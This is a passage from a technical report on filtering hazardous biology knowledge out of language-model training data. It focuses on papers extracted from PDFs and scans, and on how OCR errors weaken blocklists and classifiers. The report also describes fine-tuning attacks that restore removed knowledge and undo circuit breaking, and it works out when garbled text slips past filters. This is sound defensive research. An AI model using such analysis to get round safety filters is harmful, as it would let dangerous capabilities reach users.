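A developer may list a source as plain text or XML even though it began as PDFs. For example, the Allen Institute built peS2o, a training dataset of open-access papers, using full texts from an earlier research corpus, whose creators had extracted them from PDFs with parsing software. Developers who download peS2o don't have to convert any PDFs, but they get any errors the software made. O'Brien and colleagues used peS2o in their filtering experiment, and the institute used it for earlier Olmo models before replacing it with the olmOCR collection.

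The same thing happens on a larger scale with digitised print. Langlais and colleagues' Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Its Open Culture section consists of books and periodicals at least 80 years old, many from the 18th and 19th centuries or earlier. It includes about 2 million books from the Internet Archive. Other libraries and heritage institutions provided bulk collections, some as PDFs and some as XML in a format that stores OCR output. The file format is therefore a poor guide to how clean the text is. XML from a library may hold text that OCR software extracted from a worn page decades ago, rather than the publisher's own text found in XML from PubMed Central.

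Langlais and colleagues built their own tools to deal with poor OCR. One program quickly estimates the quality of a text by looking for short sequences of characters that it does not recognise. A slower, more accurate model labels individual errors. A third model, OCRonos, corrects errors and repairs broken words. They report that its output is generally faithful to the original, but that it can rewrite badly damaged passages. Some sentences in such a corpus may therefore be a model's reconstruction of the original text.

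Text this old is unlikely to contain much that a modern hazard filter is meant to remove, since it predates most of molecular biology. The more relevant part of Common Corpus is Open Science, which contains recent papers and theses. To build it, Langlais and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research, for papers whose licences allow free reuse. OpenAlex generally links to PDFs, so even a developer who wants only new, openly licensed papers will handle many of them, although most should be born-digital.

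### Papers that exist only as scans

The tulip paper from 1986 is unlikely to be in any of these collections. It is probably still in copyright, so a corpus of public-domain books would leave it out. arXiv opened in 1991, and few journals from the 1980s kept digital text that they could later publish as XML. If the paper is in a training corpus, a crawler most likely found the scan on the university library's website. Any filter would then have to work from the OCR text, because there would be no cleaner copy.

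No one knows how much science exists only as PDFs. The tables above count tokens by the format in which one developer obtained them, but the same text may also exist elsewhere as LaTeX or HTML. Measuring the PDF-only share would require matching individual papers across formats, for example by title or DOI (a standard identifier for publications). Papers from before the 1990s are probably far more likely than recent ones to be available only as PDFs. However, later papers often restate older findings, so a fact from a scanned paper may reach the corpus in a cleaner form.

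### What closed developers disclose, and the share of hazardous text

All the detailed figures so far come from organisations that publish their data. Other developers disclose much less. Langlais and colleagues give totals of 14 to 36 trillion tokens for recent models such as DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, whose developers have released the models but not the training data. Companies that also keep their models private tend to describe their data only in general terms, such as public web pages and licensed material.

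Applying Olmo 3's 13.6% to these larger corpora would be risky. At that share, a corpus of 36 trillion tokens would need 4.9 trillion tokens of PDF text, well above the roughly 3 trillion that Hugging Face got from years of Common Crawl, in all languages and on all subjects. The PDF share would have to be lower unless the developer repeated documents, ran a larger crawl or licensed journal archives.

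No published source appears to give the share of hazardous content that comes from PDFs. The nearest substitute is the share of scientific text that comes from PDFs. The hazardous share could be higher, because precise technical detail is probably concentrated in papers, theses and reports, which are often PDFs. It could also be lower, since web pages, encyclopedias and forums repeat some of that detail and much recent biomedical research is available as XML.

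A developer could estimate how many hazardous documents come from each source by running a hazard filter over a corpus and counting the flagged documents. But if extraction errors make the filter miss more PDFs than web pages, the count for PDFs would be too low. To correct for this, reviewers would have to check a sample of the PDFs the filter passed, ideally against the original page images.

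## How a published hazard filter treats scientific papers

The hazard filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* is probably the best documented. They trained it largely on full scientific papers but ran it almost entirely on web pages and abstracts, so their results are good evidence that filtering can work but only weak evidence of how well it works on papers extracted from PDFs.

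### The labelled papers

The labels started from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge in biology. The benchmark comes with two collections of papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. One has 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge, and the other has 66,360 on general biology. These seem to be full papers, since two passes over the proxy collection came to 305 million tokens, or about 6,200 tokens per paper in each pass.

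A filter trained only on journal papers might miss the same knowledge in a blog post or lecture notes. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, rewrite papers as magazine-style articles, lectures and multiple-choice exams, keeping the technical terms. All three kinds of rewrite are fluent text, without the broken words or muddled columns of a badly extracted PDF.

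The last group of labels came from the web. The team ran its blocklist over DCLM, the web corpus it used for training, and had Llama label about 75,000 of the flagged pages. The team instructed Llama to count a page as proxy knowledge if it met any one of the listed criteria or was a borderline case. These labels therefore come from one model applying a strict rule, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the proxy papers as expert-labelled.

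### Building the blocklist

To build the blocklist, the team took the 15,231 proxy papers in its training split and used Llama to list the scientific terms in each that rarely appear in ordinary writing. It then used Llama again to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Finally, the team dropped terms that were also common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers.

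For a filter aimed at tulip growing, the word "soil" might occur in 90 tulip papers and 900 other gardening papers. Only 9% of the papers containing it would be about tulips, so it would be dropped. A term for the base of a bulb might occur in 40 tulip papers and 50 others. Its share would be 44%, so it would be kept.

The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more. A full paper on the subject probably contains many of them, so one misread term will seldom matter, but it could matter in a short abstract.

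O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents.

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same plus web pages labelled by Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The 98% recall figure is less general than it looks because the evidence for it comes from papers in the same collection that supplied the blocklist's terms. The blocklist had already flagged every Llama-labelled web page in the second test set, so that set cannot be used to find web pages the blocklist missed. Pages that Llama labelled as proxy knowledge count as catches and harmless ones count as false alarms, which raises recall slightly and lowers precision a lot, as the table shows.

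Precision also depends on the mix of documents. The published figures imply that 43% of the first test set was proxy knowledge, a far higher share than in any web corpus. They also imply that the blocklist flagged about 54% of the harmless documents in that set, whereas it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the web corpus. The blocklist distinguishes biomedical writing from other text well but does poorly at distinguishing between kinds of biology papers.

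### The classifier and its very low threshold

The second stage is meant to make that finer distinction. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned to score text from 0 to 1 for proxy knowledge. They first tried BERT and SciBERT, two older models of the same type, which performed worse. They think ModernBERT likely did better because it can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, many more than the older models.

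Many documents are too long to score at once, so the program splits them into chunks and scores each one. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the whole document. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would mean removing a document for a roughly 1% chance that one of its chunks contained proxy knowledge. The team chose this threshold because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, and did little further tuning.

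The appendix on the classifier gives its training settings but no recall or precision, so readers can only guess its accuracy from how much it removed. In the annealing data, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents. At the low threshold of 0.0105, the classifier removed about half of those, or 4.96% of all documents. The team also tried a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02%. More than half of the documents removed at the low threshold therefore scored between 0.0105 and 0.5. Without labels for them, nobody can tell how many were proxy knowledge and how many were harmless biology.

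Running both stages on all the data, including scoring every chunk, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. Llama used about half of that extra computation to write the synthetic training examples, which a developer would only need to do once.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained all the models on the same number of tokens. For the filtered models, they made up for the removed text by repeating a little of the remaining data.

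Before testing, the team had to fix the WMDP-Bio benchmark because many of its questions could be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three existing language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. The team discarded the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868 for a more robust multiple-choice test.

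It made a second test, known as a cloze test, from 1,076 of the original questions. The model never receives the four options together. Instead, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model therefore cannot succeed by comparing the options and eliminating the odd ones.

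The table shows results for four of the models. "General abilities" is the average score on four standard tests of factual knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Filter | Removed in pretraining | Removed in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
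| Blocklist alone in pretraining, both stages in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the cloze test, the two stricter filters reduced the model's score to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, however, the model in the third row still beat guessing by 9 points, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, and discarding questions may not have completely removed the effect of those tricks.

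The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower just because they were worse at the multiple-choice format. They trained the unfiltered model and the model in the third row on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice questions, which they had also filtered with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on the more robust test, and the gap stayed the same. Missing knowledge is therefore a better explanation for most of the gap than trouble with the format.

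Small differences between the filtered models probably mean little. With 868 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two, and each row covers only one model. This would explain why the strictest filter did slightly worse than the mixed one on multiple choice. The third row's apparent gain in general abilities comes almost entirely from one reading test, on which scores varied a lot between models. The safer conclusion is that filtering did no visible harm to general abilities, apart from a 1.7-point drop in factual knowledge when the blocklist was used alone throughout.

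The filter in the second row removed less than 1% of the web documents, yet the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on the cloze test. The documents that the classifier scored highest therefore seem to have carried much of the knowledge. The lower-scoring documents that this filter missed also taught the model something, since stricter filters lowered the score further.

### Retraining on the papers themselves

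For the simulated attack, O'Brien and colleagues used the benchmark's own collection of proxy papers. The 10,000 steps covered the collection twice and took around 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The team ran the attack four times, twice updating all of the model's weights and twice training only a small add-on, which takes less compute.

Every model learned from the papers. O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the original unfiltered model after the attack, and the filtered models met that standard. This is a weaker claim than saying that they gained no hazardous knowledge, but the result is still impressive because the benchmark's questions come from the same body of papers, so the attack trained the models on material close to the test.

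For comparison, the team tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to stop producing coherent text when it starts on a forbidden subject. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers returned that model to the unfiltered model's score. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content did the same, although it had no effect on the filtered models. Circuit breaking did help when the prompt itself contained the answer, a case where filtering fails. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

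### Mostly abstracts

We can probably learn little about PDFs from these results, because the training data seems to have contained few of them. Before annealing, the pretraining text was all web pages from DCLM. It included scientific papers, but only ones that somebody had put on a web page. O'Brien and colleagues mention scientific papers as a common source of likely proxy knowledge among the pages they removed.

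peS2o is the obvious place to look for PDF text. It supplied 11.45 billion of the 50 billion annealing tokens (22.9%), spread over 31.1 million documents. That averages about 370 tokens per document, and a research paper is many times longer.

A likely explanation is the mix of documents in *peS2o*, which combines full papers with records that contain only a title and an abstract. Its documentation lists one version with 8.2 million full papers, averaging about 4,400 words, and 30.6 million abstracts, averaging about 190. Documents in a random sample of that version would be, on average, roughly four times as long as those in the annealing data, so O'Brien and colleagues must have used a different version, selected shorter documents or cut the long ones off.

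At about 1.4 tokens a word, a mix of 98% abstracts and 2% full papers would give the average of 370 tokens per document. Because full papers are so much longer, that 2% would still hold more than a quarter of the peS2o tokens, perhaps 3 billion. This estimate would be wrong if the team shortened the papers. Even 3 billion tokens would be only about 0.6% of everything the models trained on.

Abstracts are easy to filter. They probably come from catalogue records more often than from PDFs, so they should have few extraction errors, and they use the main technical terms within a few sentences. They also leave out most of a paper's detail. A model trained on the abstract of the tulip paper might learn that cold storage helps the bulbs, but not the temperature, the number of weeks or how to pack the crates.

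The full papers in peS2o did go through extraction, though of a fairly gentle kind. The dataset's first version used Grobid, a program that breaks scholarly PDFs into sections. It kept headings and paragraphs and left out figures, tables and references. The underlying corpus, *S2ORC*, also has software for LaTeX files. Grobid does no OCR, so the full text of the 1986 tulip paper would be missing from such a collection unless the library's scan had a text layer.

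### What the filter took out

O'Brien and colleagues found that the great majority of the removed annealing documents came from peS2o and DCLM. For these sources, the blocklist alone and the two-stage filter gave largely the same results. The results differed most for StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the classifier released many documents that the blocklist had flagged.

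The team gives this breakdown by source, not by original format. It does not separate full papers from abstracts, or PDFs from other files, so readers cannot work out a removal rate for papers that had been through extraction. The appendix prints two randomly chosen removals from each source. Both of the peS2o examples are abstracts, which fits the estimate above, but two documents are very weak evidence.

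Many of the other examples are plainly false alarms. The filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. Non-technical writing about COVID-19 often caused these mistakes. They occurred on clean text, so a filter can misjudge a document badly even without OCR errors.

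None of the experiments tests the filter on OCR text or compares its decisions on clean and damaged copies of the same paper. The 98% recall figure cannot replace such a test because it applies to papers from the collection used to train the filter. Scanned papers differ from those in age and vocabulary as well as text quality.

### How far the authors think the result goes

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how accurate their filter was on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it by hand would have taken a huge amount of work. Instead, they infer that the filter caught enough of the proxy knowledge because the filtered models scored close to chance. This argument is reasonable for the corpus they used, but it does not carry over to a corpus with hundreds of billions of tokens of PDF text, where the missed documents could be more numerous and more detailed.

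The team lists several other limits. The models were fairly small, trained on far less text than commercial models, and not trained to follow instructions. The unfiltered model was also weaker on the benchmark than other open models of similar size. It scored 43% on the more robust multiple-choice test, for example, while OLMo 2 7B scored 58%. The experiments covered only one subject, measured by short questions with fixed answers, and the classifier was trained only on English. A real developer would also have to decide what counts as dangerous knowledge, which the team avoided by adopting the benchmark's definition.

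The researchers still expect better filters to be a "tractable engineering problem" and don't see these problems as an inherent limit on filtering. On the EleutherAI blog, they write that they now worry more about removing too little than too much, because the blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the data and did so little damage. They expect better filters to be more effective while removing far less data.

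This optimism seems justified for biology on clean web pages, since more and better labels should reduce false alarms like those above. Badly extracted papers are harder to judge. A better classifier would not help with a paper that the blocklist never flagged, and training one to handle OCR errors would require collecting examples of them first. That also looks like engineering, but this project did not attempt it. Given the tolerance for false alarms, developers could set a lower threshold for removing poorly extracted biology papers and probably lose little general ability.

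The experiments also do not isolate how much scientific papers contributed to what the models learned. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives scores from before and after annealing, the training stage that included most of the academic text. The unfiltered model scored 36.1% on the cloze test before annealing and 36.3% after. Its multiple-choice score rose from 38.3% to 43.0%, but the annealing data also contained a lot of question-and-answer material, which may have improved its test-taking. So the model had learned nearly all the knowledge that the cloze test measures from web pages. The scientific part of the annealing data was mostly abstracts, and a stage with many full papers might have produced a different result. A direct test would compare two models trained on the same unfiltered web text, with the annealing papers filtered for only one of them. The published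 set of 18 models does not include such a pair.

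## Whether hazard filters run before or after extraction

*Deep Ignorance* filtered text that others had already extracted. A developer who starts from raw PDFs can also filter before extraction, using a file's web address, its catalogue record or images of its pages. Filtering the extracted text takes little compute and covers the whole document, but extraction errors can weaken it. Filtering before extraction avoids those errors but needs information that many PDFs lack, so doing both is probably safest. The published accounts of the two largest open PDF collections, FinePDFs and the one in Dolma 3, describe no hazard filter at any stage.

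### Three places for a filter

Suppose the university library stores the 1986 tulip paper as "scan_0417.pdf". Before extraction, a filter can use the file's address and perhaps a catalogue record with the title, journal and subject headings. A filter on the page images can use everything printed on them, including a photograph of the storage crates. After extraction, a filter has only the text, in which errors have turned the main sentence into "The tu1ip bul bs need cod soil".

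| Position | Information available | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extraction | Address, publisher, title, subject headings, sometimes an abstract | Very little, once files are matched to records | Files without a record; papers with uninformative titles |
| On the page image | Print, tables, figures, handwriting | An image of every page and a model to classify it | Meaning that depends on several pages; fine detail, if the model is small |
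| On the extracted text | All the words the extractor got right | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance* | Words the extractor garbled or left out |

### Addresses and catalogue records

Filtering by web address works well when a whole website has one purpose. For Olmo 3's web pages, Ettinger and colleagues used a list of blocked addresses to remove spam and adult sites. PDFs are harder to filter this way. The largest English sources in FinePDFs include the file hosts of GoDaddy, Squarespace and Shopify, along with Amazon's and Google's cloud storage. An address on one of these services identifies the storage company but often doesn't indicate the author or subject. Hugging Face also found that no single source dominates, so a useful list of addresses would have to be very long.

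Web addresses are more informative for scientific publishers and archives, but most of those cover many subjects. Blocking the university library's site would remove the tulip paper along with thousands of unrelated theses, and would miss any copy on the author's personal site.

A catalogue record is more useful because it describes the individual paper. To find papers that introduce or extend datasets, *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) narrowed its collection using titles and abstracts, then ran olmOCR on the selected papers. A hazard filter could drop papers before extraction if their titles and abstracts indicate a dangerous subject. This is easy for conference papers, which normally have a listed title and abstract, but a crawler often finds PDFs with no such description attached.

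No one seems to have published the share of crawled PDFs that can be matched to a bibliographic record. The web PDFs that Poznanski and colleagues used to train olmOCR suggest a rough upper limit. GPT-4o labelled 60% of 707 sampled pages as academic, 12% as brochures and 11% as legal documents, and the rest were mostly tables, diagrams and slides. Some academic PDFs, such as course handouts, have no bibliographic record, so the share with a usable one is probably below 60%. It is probably lower still in Common Crawl, which, unlike the institute's later crawl, does not concentrate on academic sites.

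Matching also requires a title or identifier, which is often available only inside the PDF. A scan with no text layer would need OCR on at least its first page. If OCR misreads a few letters, as in "Winter storage of tu1ip bulbs", a search that allows for small differences can still find the catalogue entry. The filter can then use that entry, which has the correct spelling and perhaps a clean abstract, instead of the damaged text.

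Filtering before OCR would save some computing, but probably not much. The roughly 260,000 GPU-hours estimated earlier for FinePDFs would cost about $700,000 at $2.69 an hour. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of web documents, and removing the same shares of these PDFs before OCR would save between $7,000 and $59,000. The hazardous share may be higher among scientific papers, but the saving would still be minor for a developer training a large model.

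The stronger reason to use catalogue records is that they can catch papers with badly garbled text. Suppose a crawl contains 100 scanned papers on growing tulips. A filter on catalogue records finds 40 of them, and a filter on the OCR text finds 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the text filter will find 48 of the 60 papers that the catalogue filter missed, for a combined recall of 88%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an obscure old paper is more likely to have both a poor scan and no record.

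### Checking the page image

No developer seems to have described a hazard filter that works on page images, but some have used images for simpler checks. Reflection, which trained Beam, uses them to find blank pages because its OCR model sometimes outputs text for an empty page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a program that measures contrast and searches for shapes resembling printed characters, with 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall. Recognising a dangerous subject would be much harder, since it usually requires reading the words.

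A vision-language model could read page images directly, but this would take about as much compute as OCR. Having the OCR model both transcribe pages and flag hazardous ones might take less. Before olmOCR transcribes a page, it outputs a few fields that record the language, whether the page is the right way up and whether it contains a table. A developer could add a field for hazardous content and get a judgement based on the original image for almost no extra compute. The model would need training on labelled pages, and nobody seems to have tried this.

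An OCR model might also act as an unplanned filter by refusing to transcribe some pages. Poznanski and colleagues decided against using Google's Gemini to produce their training transcriptions because it often returned an error when its output was too close to its training data. A commercial model with safety training might similarly refuse a page about a dangerous subject. A developer could not rely on this, however, because a fallback to plain parsing like olmOCR's could still add the refused page's text to the corpus.

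### Filtering the extracted text

A filter that runs after extraction can check the whole document. A paper about tulips might be titled "Notes on winter storage" but mention tulips throughout the text. Filtering at this stage also takes little enough compute to use on all of the data, and O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter over more than 400 million documents.

The main weakness of filtering after extraction is that extraction errors can hide a document's subject. Developers usually remove the worst text, but their limits can still let through a lot of garbled text. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes a corpus of scientific books and papers. The team ran OCR on scans, removed duplicates and very small files, and then dropped any document in which more than 50% of the characters were garbled. It then kept only English documents and used models to label them by type. A document with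 30% garbled characters would pass the garbled-text check, yet a blocklist might match very few of the terms in it.

Reflection's rule is stricter in one respect, because the team drops documents whose pages average below 0.8 on the OCR model's confidence score. But a document with nine pages at 0.9 and one at 0.2 averages 0.83 and stays in, even if the low-scoring page is the one that names the subject. The model may also assign high confidence to a wrong word that fits the sentence.

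Files that fail extraction completely never reach a text filter, but they pose no immediate risk because their text is not in the corpus. Partial failures are more concerning. For example, if OCR loses the page that introduces a paper's subject as tulips but keeps a later page of storage temperatures, the remaining text may pass the filter and still contain useful detail.

Cleaning the text before filtering it can cause a similar problem. Reflection's pipeline strips headers and footers and drops pages that are mainly an index or a list of references. Those pages are often full of technical terms that would help a hazard filter identify the subject. But removing them first could also prevent some false alarms, such as flagging a history paper that merely cites technical work. Since developers seem able to tolerate a fair number of false alarms, running the hazard filter on the raw extracted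 text and cleaning it afterwards is probably safer.

### The order of steps in Dolma 3 and FinePDFs

Dolma 3 and FinePDFs apply similar filters, but in a different order.

| Stage | Dolma 3 PDFs | FinePDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Before extraction | Language and spam checks, for files with born-digital text | Removal of exact copies and corrupt files |
| Extraction | olmOCR, with plain parsing as a fallback | Docling or RolmOCR |
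| After extraction | Near-duplicates; personal data; a second language check; limits on tables and numbers; topic labels | Language; exact copies; spam; near-duplicates; email and IP addresses |
| Hazard filter described | None | None |

Ettinger and colleagues checked for spam before running OCR. They removed a document if spam keywords made up more than 0.4% of its words, or more than 20 words in a 5,000-word paper. The check covers only files with born-digital text, so a scan with no text layer goes straight to OCR. A hazard filter at the same point would also skip such scans, and would miss the tulip paper unless a catalogue record was also available.

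The step most like a hazard filter is the personal-data filter, which also depends on the meaning of the text. One language model checks the first page of each document for sensitive details, then a smaller model identifies the document's type from the first 5,000 characters. The type matters because an author's name and employer are normal in a conference paper but private in a bank statement. Together, the two models and a set of rules removed 4.9% of the documents.

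A hazard filter could work in much the same way, and its judgements would also depend on the type of document. Reading only the first page would limit it, though. A paper's first page usually has the title and abstract, which identify the subject, but a thesis or conference volume may open with a title page and several pages of acknowledgements, and a dangerous chapter could come hundreds of pages later.

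FinePDFs has no hazard filter either. Its spam filter and text-quality grader score only the beginning of a document and, for longer ones, the end. This is enough to recognise a fake book, but a hazard filter with the same settings would not score the middle of a long paper. The only personal data Hugging Face removes are email and IP addresses. It publishes the collection for others to train on, and they can still add a hazard filter.

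The language step in FinePDFs could also affect a filter added later. If the confidence score for a document's most likely language is too low, Hugging Face's tool tries the next most likely one, and some documents end up under "unknown". A badly garbled English paper could therefore be left out of the English set. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and a developer who ran a similar filter on the English set alone would never check that paper. This is an inference from how the steps work, since Hugging Face gives no count of misfiled English papers.

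The order of deduplication and hazard filtering also matters. Suppose the crawl contains a clean copy of the tulip paper and a slightly garbled one, and deduplication keeps only the garbled copy. A hazard filter that runs afterwards has only that copy to score. Reflection's deduplication considers document quality when choosing which copy to keep, which should help. Filtering first and removing the whole group of near-duplicates if any copy is hazardous would be more thorough, but it would take more compute because the filter would have to score all the copies that deduplication normally removes. It would also fail for copies too garbled to be matched as duplicates. Dolma 3's method, for instance, looks for pairs of PDFs that are at least 75% similar.

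### What developers disclose

Some companies say they filter hazardous knowledge but say little about how they treat PDFs. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers used a classifier to identify harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then trained new models on the remaining text. The models kept their useful abilities, and their accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline. Much of the measured capability therefore remained. For example, if random guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

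The summary of that work does not mention PDFs or OCR, or say whether Anthropic uses the filter for its released models. Anthropic does say that it has not applied GRAM, a newer experimental method for controlling access to dual-use capabilities, to any Claude model. It also warns that some of these capabilities may be too intertwined with general knowledge for either GRAM or data filtering to separate them cleanly.

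According to the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing existing CBRN filters (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The quoted statement does not give the format of the data or the filter's recall. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this kind of filtering but reveal very little about it, which she attributed to competition and concern about copyright.

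The *Beam Model Technical Report* is unusual because it describes both the PDF pipeline and the safety filtering in some detail. PDFs make up a large part of Beam's training data. Reflection scrubbed sensitive personal data from all the pretraining data, which would include text from PDFs. But it has postponed detection tailored to individual harms, so Beam probably had no dedicated filter for weapons-related science.

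None of these statements shows that a company leaves PDF text unfiltered. A classifier run over the whole corpus after extraction will cover text from PDFs whether or not the developer mentions the format. A company might also filter PDFs separately and keep the details private. The statements include no figures for how well such a filter works on text from PDFs, and especially on text from scans.

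Test scores are a poor way to find out. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the 31% reference for human experts, and Beam scored highest. The other 12 included the larger gpt-oss model, for which OpenAI had reported a filter. Its score does not show that the filter failed, because OpenAI may have targeted a narrower range of material and a capable model can work out some answers from general biology. A fair comparison would need two versions of the same model, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered.

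### Why filtering once is not enough

A hazard filter's score applies only to the text it was calculated from. Suppose a classifier scores the garbled tulip paper 0.004, below the 0.0105 threshold in *Deep Ignorance*. Later, the developer runs better OCR on the scan and gets the correct sentence, "The tulip bulbs need cold soil". The new text might score 0.9, but if the developer reuses the old score, the paper will stay in the corpus in a form that a model can learn from more easily.

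Developers have good reasons to extract their PDFs again. Both Dolma 3 and the corpus in *Data Darwinism Part I* used early versions of olmOCR. The newer model described in *olmOCR 2* (2025) is much better at tables, so running it on the same PDFs would recover details that the first versions lost. It would also extract some files that failed the first time, which have no earlier score.

Repairing the text has the same effect as better OCR. A correction model such as OCRonos, which Langlais and colleagues used for Common Corpus, may turn "tu1ip" back into "tulip". A hazard filter that ran before the repair would miss the word, and the language model would later train on it.

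Many developers now also have a model rewrite documents for the later stages of training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used the language model Qwen3 to rewrite web pages about mathematics, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. Reflection rewrote scientific sources, including academic papers and advanced textbooks. It turned derivations from papers into self-contained problems and technical passages into tutorials or discussions. The first part of Beam's mid-training used 850 billion tokens. Of this data, 90% was new, and much of the new data came from pipelines of this kind. Reflection describes checking the rewritten science mainly for accuracy, clarity and faithfulness to the source.

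Rewriting a paper can make it easier or harder to filter. A model that rewrites the tulip paper will probably correct the spelling, which helps a blocklist match its terms. But it may also replace technical terms with everyday ones, or divide the paper into ten short problems that each contain only one listed term. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* requires two, so those problems would never reach the classifier, even though the classifier's training data included rewritten papers.

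A developer also needs to record which source files it has removed. Otherwise, a paper that the filter caught in a clean copy could return to the training data after a later, worse extraction. Reflection already stores the source document for every stretch of text in Beam's training data. With records like these, a developer that identified a paper as hazardous could find and remove all the problems and tutorials that came from it.

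Reflection's system can add new documents after a training run has started by rebuilding the part of the dataset that the model has not yet reached. A single filter pass before training would miss these documents. Filtering them separately would take little extra work, since the developer would already have a trained classifier.

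## What OCR errors do to blocklists and classifiers

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* searches each document for exact terms from a blocklist and passes suspicious documents to a classifier. A single OCR error can hide a short abstract from the blocklist, but a long paper that repeats its terms will almost always match unless the same error occurs every time. Classifiers can tolerate some misspelt words, but in one experiment on rare categories, a classifier missed noticeably more examples even though its overall accuracy hardly changed. None of the experiments described here used a hazard filter, so applying their results to one is an inference.

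### How often a term survives

Suppose OCR gets each character wrong with probability e, independently of the others. It then reads an n-letter term correctly with probability (1 − e)^n. At a 5% error rate, it reads "tulip" correctly 77% of the time, "horticulture" (12 letters) 54% of the time, and a 25-character phrase only 28% of the time. Longer terms are more likely to contain an error, which is a problem for a blocklist because technical names are often long.

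Some rules, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, require two different listed terms. If an abstract mentions "horticulture" and "floriculture" once each, OCR has to read both words correctly for the rule to flag it, which happens 29% of the time at a 5% character error rate. If the abstract mentioned four listed terms of that length once each, the rule would flag it 75% of the time.

The rule is much less likely to miss a full paper. Suppose a paper uses five 12-letter terms four times each. A term disappears only if OCR damages all four copies, which happens about 4.5% of the time. The rule misses the paper only if at least four of the five terms disappear, and the chance of that is about one in 50,000.

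| Character error rate | One 12-letter term survives | Abstract flagged (two terms, once each) | Paper flagged (five terms, four times each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 98% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.5% | 36% |

Research on searching scanned documents fits this pattern. *Noisy Text Categorization* (Vinciarelli, 2005) reviews experiments in which search engines tolerated character error rates of up to about 5% without much loss and got sharply worse only at around 20%. As with the blocklist, this is because important words usually occur several times in a document, and a query usually contains several words. Still, Chiron and colleagues estimated that OCR errors made searches miss 7% of relevant documents (cited in *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025).

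### Errors that cluster or repeat

Real OCR errors are not independent. In the English historical texts that Piryani and colleagues used, the character error rate averaged 9.9% and the word error rate 26%. If the errors were independent and the average word had five letters, about 41% of the words would be wrong. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some words, some documents, or both.

When OCR errors are concentrated in some of the scans, a blocklist catches more short texts and fewer long ones than it would if the errors were spread evenly. Suppose a collection has an average character error rate of 5%, but 80 of every 100 scans are perfect and the other 20 have an error rate of 25%. The two-term rule would flag about 80% of the abstracts instead of 29%, but only 82% of the long papers, because repeating the terms gives little protection at a 25% error rate. A developer who knows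 only the average error rate of a corpus therefore can't tell how many documents the blocklist will miss.

Repetition also doesn't help when every copy of a word contains the same error. Many fonts store "fl" as a single joined character. If the PDF's translation table has no entry for that character, the extractor may drop it and write "oriculture" for "floriculture" throughout the paper. Similarly, a rule meant to rejoin words split at the ends of lines might delete every hyphen, so that "frost-free" becomes "frostfree" and no longer matches the blocklist.

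At a 5% error rate, random errors damage a single copy of a 12-letter term 46% of the time. Because each term appears in four places, the rule would still flag the five-term paper over 99.9% of the time. If a systematic fault instead had a 46% chance of ruining each term in all four places, the rule would flag the paper 86% of the time. If the font's whole translation table is missing, every term is garbled, however long the paper is.

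Developers can often reverse systematic faults. Software can replace joined characters with separate letters and remove hyphens from both the text and the blocklist before comparing them. But this cleaning can also introduce errors. Vinciarelli deleted everything except letters, which turned "U.S." into "us". The same program would turn "tu1ip" into "tuip", which still doesn't match "tulip", and would damage any listed term that contains a number.

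### How misspelt words affect a classifier

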